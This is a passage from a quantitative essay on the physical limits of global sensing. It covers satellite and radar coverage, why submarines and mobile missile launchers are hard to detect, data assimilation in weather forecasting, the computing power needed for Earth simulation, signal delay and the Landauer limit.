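The American company Planet already photographs most of the land every day, with pixels three to four metres wide. Its images can show a new building but are usually too coarse to identify a vehicle. The NASA instrument behind the cloud figures covered the globe every one or two days, but its sharpest pixels were 250 metres wide.

Radar fleets have grown quickly. ICEYE had launched 76 satellites by July 2026, some of them for governments, and now offers detail as fine as 16 centimetres. In slides from June, Tolpekin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work for the company, give its revisit rate as five to ten times a day "anywhere on Earth". The fleet can revisit a chosen place that often, but it cannot cover the whole surface at that rate. Each of the newest satellites takes up to 500 images a day. If every image covered a square five kilometres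 on each side, 76 satellites working at that rate would need about five months to cover all land once. By contrast, NISAR, an American and Indian radar satellite, maps nearly all land and ice twice every 12 days, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF satellite facility to manage massive NASA data surge*.

The longer the gap between looks, the harder a mobile launcher is to find, because the area it could have reached grows with the square of the gap. Ten looks a day leave gaps of 2.4 hours. A launcher that drives at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 120 kilometres by the next look, an area of 45,000 square kilometres, or 1,800 radar spots. With a look every 15 minutes, a rate that ICEYE says its newest satellites make "more accessible", the area shrinks to 490 square kilometres, or about 20 spots. The area is smaller still if the launcher has to keep to roads, but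 tree cover and decoys make it harder to find.

Governments are buying this kind of persistence. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, has launched more than 200 in the past few years, many of them for a large network of smaller craft. By the agency's own figures, the network can watch some places constantly but not the whole planet. The NRO (2026) counts more than 400,000 "collections" by the network in 2025, or about 1,100 a day. If a collection is a single look, that is enough to check the same 11 or so sites every 15 minutes. The agency doesn't define the word, though, and one collection might be a long recording or cover a wide area. Defense One (2024) quoted the NRO's director, Christopher Scolese, as saying "Now you can't hide because you're constantly being looked at." In 2026 the agency's deputy director made the more modest claim that the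 satellites make it harder for adversaries to hide.

Machi (2026) reports in *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* that the network now also supports the tracking of moving targets on the ground. Radars detect these targets by the frequency shift that their motion causes in the echo. The method can search wide areas without fine detail, but it stops detecting a launcher when the launcher parks.

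FireSat's first three operational satellites reached orbit in July 2026. Muon Space (2026) says they can detect fires five metres square and will pass over every fire-prone region at least twice a day. The plan is to observe these regions every hour by 2029 and, according to HeliOps' *First EFA Operational FireSats Reach Orbit*, every 20 minutes in the early 2030s. The sensors can see through smoke and thin cloud, but thick cloud absorbs infrared, so Muon Space's claim that they see through clouds is only partly true.

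AI has made the resulting archives much easier to search. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that condenses images and other measurements from many instruments into 64 bytes for each ten-metre square of land. To map oil palm plantations, say, a user labels a few hundred examples, and a simple program finds similar squares elsewhere. Across 15 mapping tests, the model's errors were on average about 24 percent lower than those of the next-best method. The model's summary of all land for one year takes up roughly 95 terabytes, less data than a quarter of a second of the raw one-metre stream.

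The saving comes from leaving out whatever does not help to describe a place over the year. The model can summarise a period in which no satellite took a picture by inferring it from the pictures before and after. This works for a forest, which will almost certainly still be there, but not for a lorry, which may have moved. Google's released maps are also annual, covering 2017 to 2024, so they could reveal a new enrichment plant but not where a launcher was last night.

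Seawater blocks light and radio waves, so satellites measure only the sea's surface and top few tens of metres, and measuring deeper water requires instruments in the sea. The main network is Argo, an international fleet of drifting robots that sink, usually to 2,000 metres, and record temperature and saltiness on the way back up. *Argo at a Crossroads*, by Dove, Forget and colleagues, gives its target size as 4,700 floats, including 1,200 built to go deeper. At full strength, there would be one float for every 77,000 square kilometres of ocean, roughly the area of Scotland. The data arrive quickly once a float surfaces. NOAA's *AOML US Argo DAC Monthly Metrics* (2026) reports a median delay of 3.3 hours for the 2,302 floats its American data centre was handling in June.

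Over 25 years Argo has made more than three million of these measurements from the depths to the surface, an average of about 330 a day for the entire ocean. Dove and colleagues put the cost of each at under $250, against more than $10,000 from a ship. At $250 each, taking one measurement in every square kilometre of sea would cost $90 billion.

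## What stays hidden under water, under ground and behind decoys

Satellites measure little below the Earth's surface. Rock and metal make up over 99.8 percent of the planet's volume, and the deepest borehole, on Russia's Kola Peninsula, goes down 12.3 kilometres, or 0.2 percent of the way to the centre. The ocean is 3.7 kilometres deep on average, and almost no sunlight gets past the top 200 metres. Most of this volume has no bearing on the three claims because no weapons are hidden there, but the water above a submarine and the earth or concrete above a bunker do matter.

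### Radio and light in seawater

Salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave that enters it drives electric currents, which turn the wave's energy into heat. The *skin depth* δ is the distance over which the wave's strength falls to 37 percent (1/e):

δ = 1 ÷ √(π × f × μ × σ)

Here f is the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of water (4π × 10^-7 henries per metre, the same as for empty space) and σ is the conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre for seawater. At 10 kilohertz the skin depth is 2.5 metres. A hundred metres down, the wave has crossed 40 skin depths and has 4 × 10^-18 of its original strength.

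Lower frequencies reach deeper, but cutting the frequency a hundredfold increases the depth only tenfold, so even a 100-hertz wave has a skin depth of 25 metres. Navies use low frequencies to send short orders to submarines, but the waves are too long for imaging. At 10 kilohertz, the wavelength in air is 30 kilometres. The much shorter waves of imaging radar satellites get only millimetres into the sea. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* advises scepticism about claims that quantum radar will be a "submarine killer", citing its short range and sensitivity to noise. Quantum radar also sends out radio waves, so skin depth is another reason for scepticism.

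Blue light penetrates farther. It falls to 37 percent of its original intensity in about 50 metres in the clearest ocean water, about 20 metres in water with a moderate amount of plankton, and a few metres in murky coastal water. A *lidar* fires laser pulses and times the reflected light. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) mentions a Chinese project to pinpoint submarines with satellite lidar at depths of up to 500 metres.

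A rough calculation shows how hard that would be. A one-joule pulse of blue light contains 2.4 × 10^18 photons. Travelling 500 metres down and 500 back up through the clearest water leaves about two in every billion. A perfectly white hull would scatter those in all directions, and a one-metre mirror on a satellite 500 kilometres up would catch roughly one in 10^12. The satellite would therefore receive about one photon for every 200 pulses, and fewer from a real submarine, which is not white. In water with moderate plankton, the loss is as large at a depth of only 200 metres. But at 200 metres in the clearest water, the mirror could collect several hundred photons a pulse from the white hull, so the loss of light would not by itself hide a shallow submarine there.

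According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), a satellite moves so fast that its lidar must fire about 2,000 one-joule pulses a second to hit a ten-metre-wide hull three times. That takes two kilowatts of laser light to search a single narrow line. Cloud scatters the beam, so lidar is no better than an ordinary camera in overcast weather.

### Magnetism and gravity

A steady magnetic field passes through seawater as easily as through air, and a submarine is thousands of tonnes of steel that the Earth's field magnetises. The trouble is how fast the signal fades. The hull behaves like a bar magnet with a north and a south pole. The field of a single pole would fall with the square of distance, but from far away the two opposite poles almost coincide and nearly cancel. What is left falls with the cube:

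B = μ × m ÷ (2π × r³)

In the MIT bachelor's thesis *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Coy (2025) estimates that a new American missile submarine has a magnetic moment of a little over a million ampere square metres. A moment of one million would produce a field of 0.2 nanotesla one kilometre away, about 1/250,000 of the Earth's own field. At ten kilometres, the submarine's field would be a thousand times weaker than at one.

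Because the field weakens with the cube of distance, a sensor ten times as sensitive detects the submarine only 2.15 times as far away. Noise is a bigger obstacle than sensitivity. The best laboratory magnetometers can already register fields weaker than that of a submarine ten kilometres away. But Coy cites an airborne experiment with a quantum magnetometer in which random fluctuations of about 0.01 nanotesla remained after the researchers had filtered out what noise they could. By the formula, the submarine's field drops to that level at 2.7 kilometres. A quantum detector made for American naval helicopters, which relies on the spin of helium atoms, has a range of 1.2 kilometres, according to its maker.

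Kubiak (2020), in *Quantum Technology and Submarine Near-Invulnerability*, reports estimates that superconducting magnetometers could detect submarines at six kilometres or more. He argues that even a 100-kilometre range would not change much, because searchers would still need to know roughly where to look. Extending the detection range from 1.2 kilometres to 100 would require detecting a field about 580,000 times weaker.

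Suppose a sensor could detect every submarine within ten kilometres. Each sensor would cover 314 of the ocean's 362 million square kilometres, so a global network would need 1.15 million of them, or about 1.4 million with enough overlap to leave no gaps. That is about 300 times the planned size of the Argo float network. At an illustrative price of $50,000 each, the sensors would cost $70 billion, which a large state could afford. If their range were only 1.2 kilometres, the network would need 97 million. Coy objects on practical grounds that storms and sea life would damage the sensors, rivals could sabotage them, and nobody could lay out such a network without the other side noticing and preparing.

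Gravity is even less promising. A 20,000-tonne submarine hovering at a constant depth displaces 20,000 tonnes of water, so it adds no mass and hardly changes the gravity far away. It still produces a small signal because its mass is unevenly distributed, with heavy machinery low in the hull. If its centre of mass is half a metre below the centre of the displaced water, the pull one kilometre away changes by about 10^-12 metres per second squared, a thousand times less than if the submarine's whole mass were extra. A one-centimetre rise in sea level over a wide area has about 3,000 times the effect. Kubiak notes that nobody can shield a hull from gravity sensors, but that gravity maps from space have a resolution of around 100 kilometres and might at best reach ten.

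### Listening

Sound travels much farther through seawater than radio waves do. A 100-hertz hum can travel hundreds of kilometres before absorption halves its power, while a radio wave of the same frequency loses half its power in nine metres. *Passive sonar* uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up the noise of a submarine's pumps, gears and propeller without revealing the listener. But waves, rain, shrimp and tens of thousands of merchant ships also make noise, and listeners have to distinguish the submarine from this background.

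Combining recordings from several hydrophones can make a submarine easier to detect. If a computer aligns the recordings for sound from one direction, the submarine's hum adds in step and its power grows with the square of the number of hydrophones. Background noise adds at random, so its power grows only in proportion to that number. A hundred hydrophones can therefore improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of up to a hundred. Where sound spreads evenly in all directions, its power falls with the square of distance, so a hundredfold improvement increases the detection range tenfold. Reducing the submarine's radiated sound power by a factor of a hundred cancels that gain.

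Listening longer also helps, but with diminishing returns. When a faint sound resembles the noise around it, listening a hundred times as long can detect a signal about ten times weaker, if the submarine and the sea stay much the same. But both soon change, and the sea bends and scatters sound so that distant hydrophones no longer receive matching copies.

Published ranges for detecting submarines vary widely. Stefanick reports a Chinese naval study that modelled American sensors in the Miyako Strait, between two Japanese islands. Against a slow submarine, a large array on the seabed had a range of 5 to 63 kilometres, while an array towed by a ship had a range of only 1 to 6 kilometres. A fast, noisier submarine could be detected up to 90 kilometres away. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. *Climate Change and Military Power*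 (2024) finds that warming is shortening the range of underwater detection in most of the areas it studied. Nuclear submarines have become so hard to hear that HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, both armed with nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

*Active sonar* sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so a submarine cannot hide from it by being quiet. But the sound has to travel to the submarine and back before the sonar can detect it, while the submarine can hear the pulse on its way out. The submarine can therefore usually detect the sonar well before the sonar detects the submarine, and turn away.

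### Searching for something that moves

A search for a stationary object ends. The searcher sweeps the area in strips, like somebody mowing a lawn, and finds the object by the last strip at the latest. A moving submarine may wander into a strip that the searcher has already swept. If it moves at random, the chance of finding it is

P = 1 − e^(−C)

where C is the total area swept divided by the area to search. Sweeping an area equal to the whole region gives 63 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes three times the region's area, 99 percent takes 4.6 times, and no amount of sweeping gives certainty.

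Stefanick applies this to ten attack submarines hunting five missile submarines in three million square kilometres, about the size of the area where he assumes Russian missile submarines patrol. He favours the hunters by assuming that they detect everything within ten kilometres, have no false alarms, know which part of the region each target is in and meet no resistance. Their chance of finding all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180 days. American missile submarines patrol an area roughly ten times larger.

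Real sensors also make mistakes. A detector sensitive enough to pick up faint signals also reports submarines that aren't there, and making it less sensitive causes it to miss real ones. A search involves thousands or millions of detection decisions an hour, nearly all of them about empty water, so even a low error rate produces many false contacts. Tracking software then links contacts into paths, and it can link false ones into a convincing path for a submarine that doesn't exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above some density of false alarms a tracker can fail even with unlimited computing power, which makes false alarms a more serious limit for an AI system than any shortage of chips.

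Following a submarine from its port avoids the need to search for it at sea. American attack submarines followed Soviet ones this way during the Cold War, and Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". So a fleet of missile submarines can be tracked if its boats are noisy and its enemy's are quiet. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia and China.

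A small underwater drone can't carry enough energy to follow a submarine for months, so it would have to hand over to another drone wherever the submarine happened to be. If drones can communicate over ten kilometres, an ocean region of ten million square kilometres would need about 100,000 of them waiting, and communicating that far would probably reveal them. The defender has an easier job near home, where it can recharge its drones, lay fixed sensors and send out decoys. A Russian design bureau advertises an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres.

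### The dispute over transparent oceans

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez 2026, *International Security*) examines the technologies that analysts most often expect to expose missile submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustic sensors and AI. In a talk on the same subject, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez also included lidar and described the method as an order-of-magnitude analysis of whether each technology could improve detection enough to matter.

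Only AI applied to passive sonar passed. Sanchez argued that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what currently limits detection. As with the magnetometers above, a better instrument in the same noisy surroundings mostly records the noise more precisely. Satellites and lidar would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future. AI does address a real limit, because passive sonar depends on recognising a submarine in a recording that is mostly other sounds. But the results in the unclassified literature suggested gradual progress, and the 2026 article concludes that a threat to missile submarines is "highly unlikely" in the coming decades.

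Suppose, as an illustration of gradual progress, that AI let a sonar work with a quarter of the signal it needs today. Its range would double where sound spreads evenly in all directions, and it would cover four times the area. That would be a large improvement by naval standards, but it would still leave most of an ocean unsearched, and a submarine that radiated a quarter as much sound would cancel the gain. Stefanick adds that neural networks in published tests still get worse as the signal sinks into the noise, and that the defender has better data to train on because it can record its own waters all year and knows which vessels are in them.

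The best-known opposing forecast comes from Bradbury and colleagues, a panel at the Australian National University. They estimate an 80 percent chance that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s, rising to 88 percent if submarines get no better at hiding. They imagine a dense network of satellites, drones and seabed instruments that detects magnetic, chemical, biological and other traces as well as sound. They don't analyse today's devices because, they reasonably argue, nobody can predict science in detail more than about a decade ahead, and the surprises can be large.

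The 80 percent estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. At a two-day workshop, the panel listed developments that might matter and judged how strongly each would affect the next. Software then combined those judgements with opinions the panel drew from 16 publications. The panel judged that if a state can build the mesh, the oceans will "very likely" (90 percent) become transparent, so the result depends heavily on assuming what is in dispute. The report calculates no detection range for any sensor. It also counts a study that used DNA in seawater to find sharks as evidence that sensors for the quietest submarines are "very likely".

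Nuclear reactors emit antineutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole Earth. A submarine could not block them, but they are hard to detect because they pass through detectors too. Extrapolating from experiments beside power stations, we can expect a detector with a thousand tonnes of liquid to register one or two a day from a submarine reactor running at full power ten kilometres away, and fewer at patrol speed.

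Asia Times reports David Stupples's view that AI could combine data from many sensors into one picture and predict where submarines will go. Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* questions whether navies can rely on submarines staying ahead of uncrewed vessels forever. Combining many weak, independent signals can produce a strong one, but only if each contains some trace of the submarine. Beyond a few kilometres, magnetic, gravitational and optical signals contain almost none.

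9DASHLINE's *Quantum Sensors and Submarine Invulnerability* (2023) warns against dismissing surprises and gives the F-117 as an example. In the 1970s, its engineers had to cut an aircraft's radar signature by a factor of 10,000, and they succeeded. That surprise, however, helped the side that was hiding.

The disagreement is partly about dates, since Stefanick's forecast covers about 20 years and the panel's covers 30 or more. Faster research by AI could bring those dates closer together. It could not change the cube law or the skin depth, so a breakthrough would have to come from a signal that researchers have not yet learned to use. The most likely candidate is the submarine's wake. A moving hull leaves turbulence and slow underwater waves that sometimes reach the surface, where radar can detect them. American and Soviet scientists have worked on this since the 1970s. According to Stefanick,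 the effect weakens sharply when the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong, and no public evidence shows that it works for tracking missile submarines on patrol. For the next two decades, the case that submarines will stay hidden is much better supported.

### Explosions, tunnels and rooms

Rock blocks light, and it blocks most radio waves within metres, but vibrations can travel through the whole planet, so an underground nuclear explosion is hard to conceal. A common rule for hard rock gives the seismic magnitude as 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y, where Y is the explosive yield in kilotons of TNT. One kiloton produces a magnitude of about 4.5, which instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was probably smaller than a kiloton, and stations around the world detected it.

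An underground nuclear explosion is easier to detect than to distinguish from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and mainly makes pressure waves, whereas an earthquake slides rock sideways and makes strong shear waves as well. A tester could muffle the blast by setting it off in a huge cavity, which can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70. A one-kiloton explosion would then register at about magnitude 3.1, a range in which more than 100,000 natural earthquakes occur each year. Seismometers also can't detect a bomb that is built without a test, and the United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having tested its design.

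A finished tunnel makes no sound, but it weakens gravity above it because the missing rock isn't replaced by an equal mass, as the water displaced by a submarine is. A tunnel four metres wide and 20 metres down reduces gravity directly above it by about 2 × 10^-7 metres per second squared, which a good field instrument can measure. Kubiak expects quantum instruments to cut the time for a reading from minutes to perhaps a second. The surveyor still has to stand almost directly above the tunnel, which is rarely possible in a hostile country.

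Radio waves pass through ordinary walls more easily than through rock. At a few gigahertz they go through plaster and brick, and their echoes can reveal people moving or even breathing in the next room. Metal stops them. By the skin-depth formula, a one-gigahertz wave penetrates less than three thousandths of a millimetre into aluminium, and kitchen foil is about six times that thick. Heat cameras show only how warm the outside of a wall is. A nearby sensor can therefore often detect that a building is occupied, but learning what the people inside are working on usually takes a microphone, a computer intrusion or an informant.

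### Mobile launchers and false alarms

A mobile missile launcher is perhaps 20 metres long, and a satellite pointed at the right spot in clear weather can photograph it on a road. Its crew tries to avoid detection by moving it, hiding it in tunnels, in forests or under camouflage nets, and making it look like something else. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks. The US Air Force's survey afterwards found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single one, as opposed to decoys, trucks and other objects that resembled them. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but when launchers are rare among similar objects, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false detections than real ones.

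Suppose a country has 300 launchers among 100 million vehicles, and an AI system examines a picture of every one. It correctly flags 99 percent of the launchers, or 297. What the flags are worth depends almost entirely on how often it mistakes an ordinary vehicle for a launcher:

| Ordinary vehicles wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.03 percent |
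| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 23 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 75 percent |

A system that correctly dismisses 999 of every thousand ordinary vehicles would therefore be wrong about 997 of every thousand vehicles it flags. A second look helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first look's, but often they aren't, because a long tanker lorry that resembles a launcher one day will still resemble one the next. Knowing the country's roads and bridges helps more, because many of them can't carry a loaded launcher. Ruling out cars and vans might also leave a million candidates instead of 100 million, which would cut false alarms a hundredfold. AI is good at this kind of sorting, so it probably endangers mobile launchers more than it endangers submarines.

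Decoys undo much of the gain, because their builders design them to pass the test. If the country puts out ten good decoys for each launcher, even the system in the last row of the table flags nearly 3,000 decoys, and only 9 percent of the objects it flags are launchers. To tell the two apart, the searcher needs to find a feature of the real launcher that the builder forgot or couldn't afford to copy, such as the weight on the tyres or the habits of the crew.

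The detector can also miss launchers. If it has an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all 300 is about 5 percent. Lowering its threshold would catch more of them but bring back the false alarms. At any threshold, it would miss a launcher parked in a tunnel, because the launcher never appears in the pictures.

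## Combining, moving and processing the data

Even where nobody is hiding anything, sensors leave most of the planet unmeasured at any given moment. A planetary system has to calculate the missing values from the readings it has before those readings go out of date.

A system is *observable* if someone who knows the rules it follows can work out its full state from the measurements available. Suppose a car drives along a straight road at a steady speed, and a roadside device reports its position every second. Two positions are enough to calculate the speed, so the system is observable. If the device reported only the speed, no number of readings would reveal where the car was, and a faster computer would not help. The same problem arises with a launcher parked in one of fifty tunnels, because the satellite pictures look identical whichever tunnel it is in.

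The owner may not need the full state, though. Speed readings alone show how far the car has travelled since noon, which is enough for some purposes.

### One cycle of data assimilation

*Data assimilation* combines a model's forecast with new measurements to estimate the present state. *Data assimilation concepts and methods* (2002), a set of lecture notes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains it using the example of estimating a room's temperature. Any evidence can contribute if it has a realistic error estimate, including, in this example, the fact that everyone in the room is wearing a jumper.

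Suppose a model forecasts 20 degrees with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 23 with a typical error of 1. The best estimate is a weighted average that favours whichever has the smaller error:

- Weight on the reading: 2² ÷ (2² + 1²) = 0.8
- Estimate: 20 + 0.8 × (23 − 20) = 22.4 degrees
- Error of the estimate: 1 ÷ √(1/2² + 1/1²) = 0.9 degrees

The result is slightly more accurate than the thermometer alone, so even a poor forecast improves the estimate. The model then starts from 22.4 degrees and forecasts the temperature at the next reading.

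If errors double between readings, that forecast will be off by about 1.8 degrees, and the next reading will bring the error back to 0.9. The cycle can continue indefinitely, with the error settling at 0.87 degrees. Without new readings, the error would grow about a thousandfold in ten steps.

A reading can also correct the estimate for a place that has no thermometer. Suppose the hall forecast usually errs in the same direction as the bedroom forecast, but by half as much. If the bedroom estimate is raised by 2.4 degrees, the hall estimate is raised by 1.2.

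The formula assumes that errors are independent and average to zero. If somebody tampers with the thermometer so that it reads five degrees too high, the estimate will be four degrees too high, and its calculated error will still be 0.9. The lecture notes also warn of an "incest problem", in which forecasters use a forecast to interpret a satellite measurement and then treat the result as independent evidence. Intelligence analysts make the same mistake when they count two reports from one informant as two sources.

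### A billion unknowns

ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and, after quality checks, makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments. *GraphDOP* (2024) reports that the centre's data assimilation uses more than 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle. In a history of its methods, ECMWF says it must estimate around a billion unknowns, or about 50 for every observation used.

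Observations alone can't determine the state of the atmosphere, because infinitely many states would fit them equally well. A model's forecast supplies the rest, carrying forward information from earlier observations. Where readings are sparse, the published weather map is mostly that forecast.

ECMWF's method, called 4D-Var, starts from an earlier forecast of a 12-hour period. It compares each observation with the forecast for the same moment. It then adjusts the starting state until the new forecast fits the observations as well as possible without moving too far from the earlier one. To save time, it calculates most of these adjustments with a coarser, simplified model.

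The method also needs an estimate of how an error in one place relates to errors elsewhere, as with the bedroom and the hall. A full table for a billion unknowns would have 5 × 10^17 entries and take up about two exabytes, some 250,000 times as much storage as the kilometre-scale model of the Earth. ECMWF instead estimates these relationships partly from a set of parallel runs with slightly different inputs. Keeping a kilometre-scale simulation in step with the real Earth may be harder than running it, and ECMWF says it is still an open question whether 4D-Var is computationally feasible at that scale.

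The shortage of observations matters less than the ratio of 50 to 1 suggests. Weather is *chaotic*, so small differences in its starting state grow into large ones, but errors grow only in some directions. The *Lyapunov exponent* of a direction is the average rate at which a small error grows along it, and a negative exponent means that the error shrinks by itself. *Data assimilation as a nonlinear dynamical systems problem* (2007) cites work showing that the number of observations needed to track a flow depends on how many positive exponents it has and how large they are. *Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics* (2020) describes proofs, for simplified systems, that the uncertainty eventually remains only in directions where errors grow or stay the same size.

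The sensor resolution needed depends on the kind of flow. Inubushi and Caulfield (2025), in *Dimensional dependence of synchronisation in turbulence*, simulated a turbulent two-dimensional fluid and fed only its large-scale motions into a second simulation. The small-scale motions in the two simulations came to match once the observations included motions nearly as small as those the driving force produced. About 44 continually updated numbers, based on a count of the waves involved, were enough to recover the flow on a grid of 16,384 points.

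In three-dimensional turbulence, the observations have to include waves as short as roughly three centimetres in air near the ground, about 30 times the Kolmogorov scale. At the scale of continents, the atmosphere is thin enough to behave somewhat like a two-dimensional fluid, but inside a storm cloud it is fully three-dimensional. Sparse readings can therefore reveal a large pressure system but not the individual gusts within one grid cell. Both results assume a perfect model and error-free observations, so a real system would need more data.

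### Simulating the whole Earth

The fastest kilometre-scale models run on exascale computers, which can do at least 10^18 calculations a second. Klocke and colleagues simulated the Earth on 20,480 chips of JUPITER, a German exascale computer, at 145.7 times real time, or about ten minutes per simulated day. If each chip drew its rated 680 watts, together they would draw 14 megawatts and use 2.3 megawatt-hours per simulated day. The researchers timed only three simulated hours and did not count the time to start the model.

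In *SD3*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a higher speed of 205.7 simulated days per day on 24,576 chips in China, but with a coarser grid of 1.5 kilometres. Halving the grid spacing takes about eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many columns of air and the time steps must be half as long. By this rule, SD3 would manage about 119 days per day at 1.25 kilometres, slower than the German run, and its ocean model is much simpler. Its record of routine use is more impressive. Since 2021 it has produced two ten-day forecasts every day, on a grid that averages six kilometres worldwide and narrows to 2.5 kilometres over China.

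The table applies the same rule to finer grids. It gives the power needed just to keep pace with the real weather, assuming the same efficiency and number of layers as in Klocke and colleagues' run.

| Grid spacing | Power to simulate one day per day | Put another way |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 kilometres | 96 kilowatts | about 40 people's share of human energy use |
| 100 metres | 190 megawatts | a large datacentre |
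| 10 metres | 190 gigawatts | about 5 percent of the world's electricity |
| 1 metre | 190 terawatts | about nine times all human energy use |

A forecast has to run much faster than the weather. Finishing a ten-day forecast in an hour would take 240 times as much power as running it in real time, or 45 gigawatts on the 100-metre grid. Better chips will lower these figures, but a metre-scale forecast of the whole planet is far beyond any machine now planned.

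Destination Earth, a European Union programme, uses models like these to build *digital twins*, simulations that people can keep matched to the real planet or use to test what-if scenarios. One twin simulates extreme weather globally on a 4.4-kilometre grid and can zoom in on a region at 500 to 750 metres. Another simulates the climate over decades on a grid of about five kilometres.

AI weather models take much less time and energy to run. They learn from past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over several hours, and then repeat that step to forecast further ahead. Slides from ECMWF (2026) compare an AI forecast that took two minutes with a physics-based one that took an hour. ECMWF's *Annual report 2025* describes the centre's own AI system, which produces a set of 51 forecasts to show the range of likely outcomes. When the first version went into service, ECMWF said that it ran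 over ten times faster than the physics-based system and used about 1,000 times less energy. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026) records that a second version replaced it on 12 May 2026.

Much of that saving comes from the AI model's coarser grid, which was 31 kilometres against nine for the physics model. Coarsening the physics model to 31 kilometres would cut its energy use about fortyfold by the rule of eight, so at equal detail the AI saving may be nearer 25-fold. A study by Thomas Rieutord in *Weather*, which also counted the energy used in training, found that AI models used at least 21 times less energy over a year of operation (*AI weather models use at least 21 times less energy*, 2026).

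Savings can be larger in climate simulation. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model called ACE2 uses about 700 times less energy than a physics model of similar resolution, judging by the rated power of the hardware. ACE2 takes six-hour steps and tracks fewer variables. Klocke and colleagues' model recalculates the air every ten seconds, so it takes 2,160 steps for each of ACE2's.

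AI models still depend on physics models for most of their training data and usually for their starting state. Researchers are trying to forecast directly from observations instead. Beucler and colleagues note that AI models can do worse than physics models on record-breaking extremes, which are missing from the training data.

Two other weaknesses matter more for controlling the weather than for forecasting it, because a controller needs to predict the effects of actions that nobody has tried. When researchers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide in one version of ACE2, the simulated atmosphere adjusted far too quickly, within about 90 days, and the model violated conservation of energy. A later version improved after training on simulations in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature varied independently.

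Some AI models also underestimate how much small disturbances grow, so a system using them to look for a small push that could turn a hurricane might miss it. However, AI models need little computing power to calculate which changes to the starting state would most affect a chosen outcome. Beucler and colleagues report that such calculations can give physically sensible answers for extreme events.

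### Signal delay

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 299,792 kilometres a second. Points on opposite sides of the Earth are 20,015 kilometres apart along the surface, so a signal following that route takes at least 67 milliseconds. In glass fibre, where light moves at about two thirds of its full speed, the trip takes about 100 milliseconds. Relaying a signal through a geostationary satellite takes at least 240 milliseconds.

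A central controller on the far side of the world therefore can't respond to a reading in less than 134 milliseconds, while a controller one kilometre from the sensor could respond in seven millionths of a second. The faster the target changes, the more this delay affects control. In 134 milliseconds, a launcher on a road moves about two metres and a long-range missile almost a kilometre.

Most present delays are far longer than the speed of light requires. The median delay for American Argo data is 3.3 hours, about 180,000 times the 67-millisecond minimum. ECMWF waits for observations to arrive, though it now adds new ones while 4D-Var is running. Faster satellite links and better software could remove most of this waiting.

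Capacity is easier to increase than speed. One commercial optical fibre can carry around 20 terabits a second, so a little over 400 could bring the video of every person on Earth to one building.

Text takes far less computing to analyse than video does. If each person speaks 15,000 words a day, humanity speaks about 1.2 × 10^14 words a day. A language model with ten billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^10 calculations to process one word fragment. Processing all of this speech in real time would take about 4 × 10^19 calculations a second, or around 100,000 of today's AI chips and 100 megawatts. One large datacentre could do it, so the obstacles to such surveillance are recording the conversations and judging them correctly.

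### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. A box containing a single molecule shows why. A partition divides the box in half, and the molecule stands for 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started.

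To do this, an experimenter removes the partition, so the molecule can wander through the full volume V, and then slowly pushes in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. At temperature T the molecule exerts an average pressure of kT ÷ v when the volume is v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The work the piston does is this pressure added up over the change in volume:

W = ∫ (kT ÷ v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

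The molecule has the same average energy at the end as at the start, so all the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin the heat is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. This minimum is called the *Landauer limit*.

The molecular record of the atmosphere contains 3.7 × 10^45 bits, so erasing it once would release at least 1.1 × 10^25 joules. The Earth absorbs 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 3.8 × 10^24 joules a year, and would take 2.8 years to absorb that much energy. Rewriting the record every second would take nearly 3 percent of the Sun's output, and one rewrite per second would still be far too slow to keep the record up to date.

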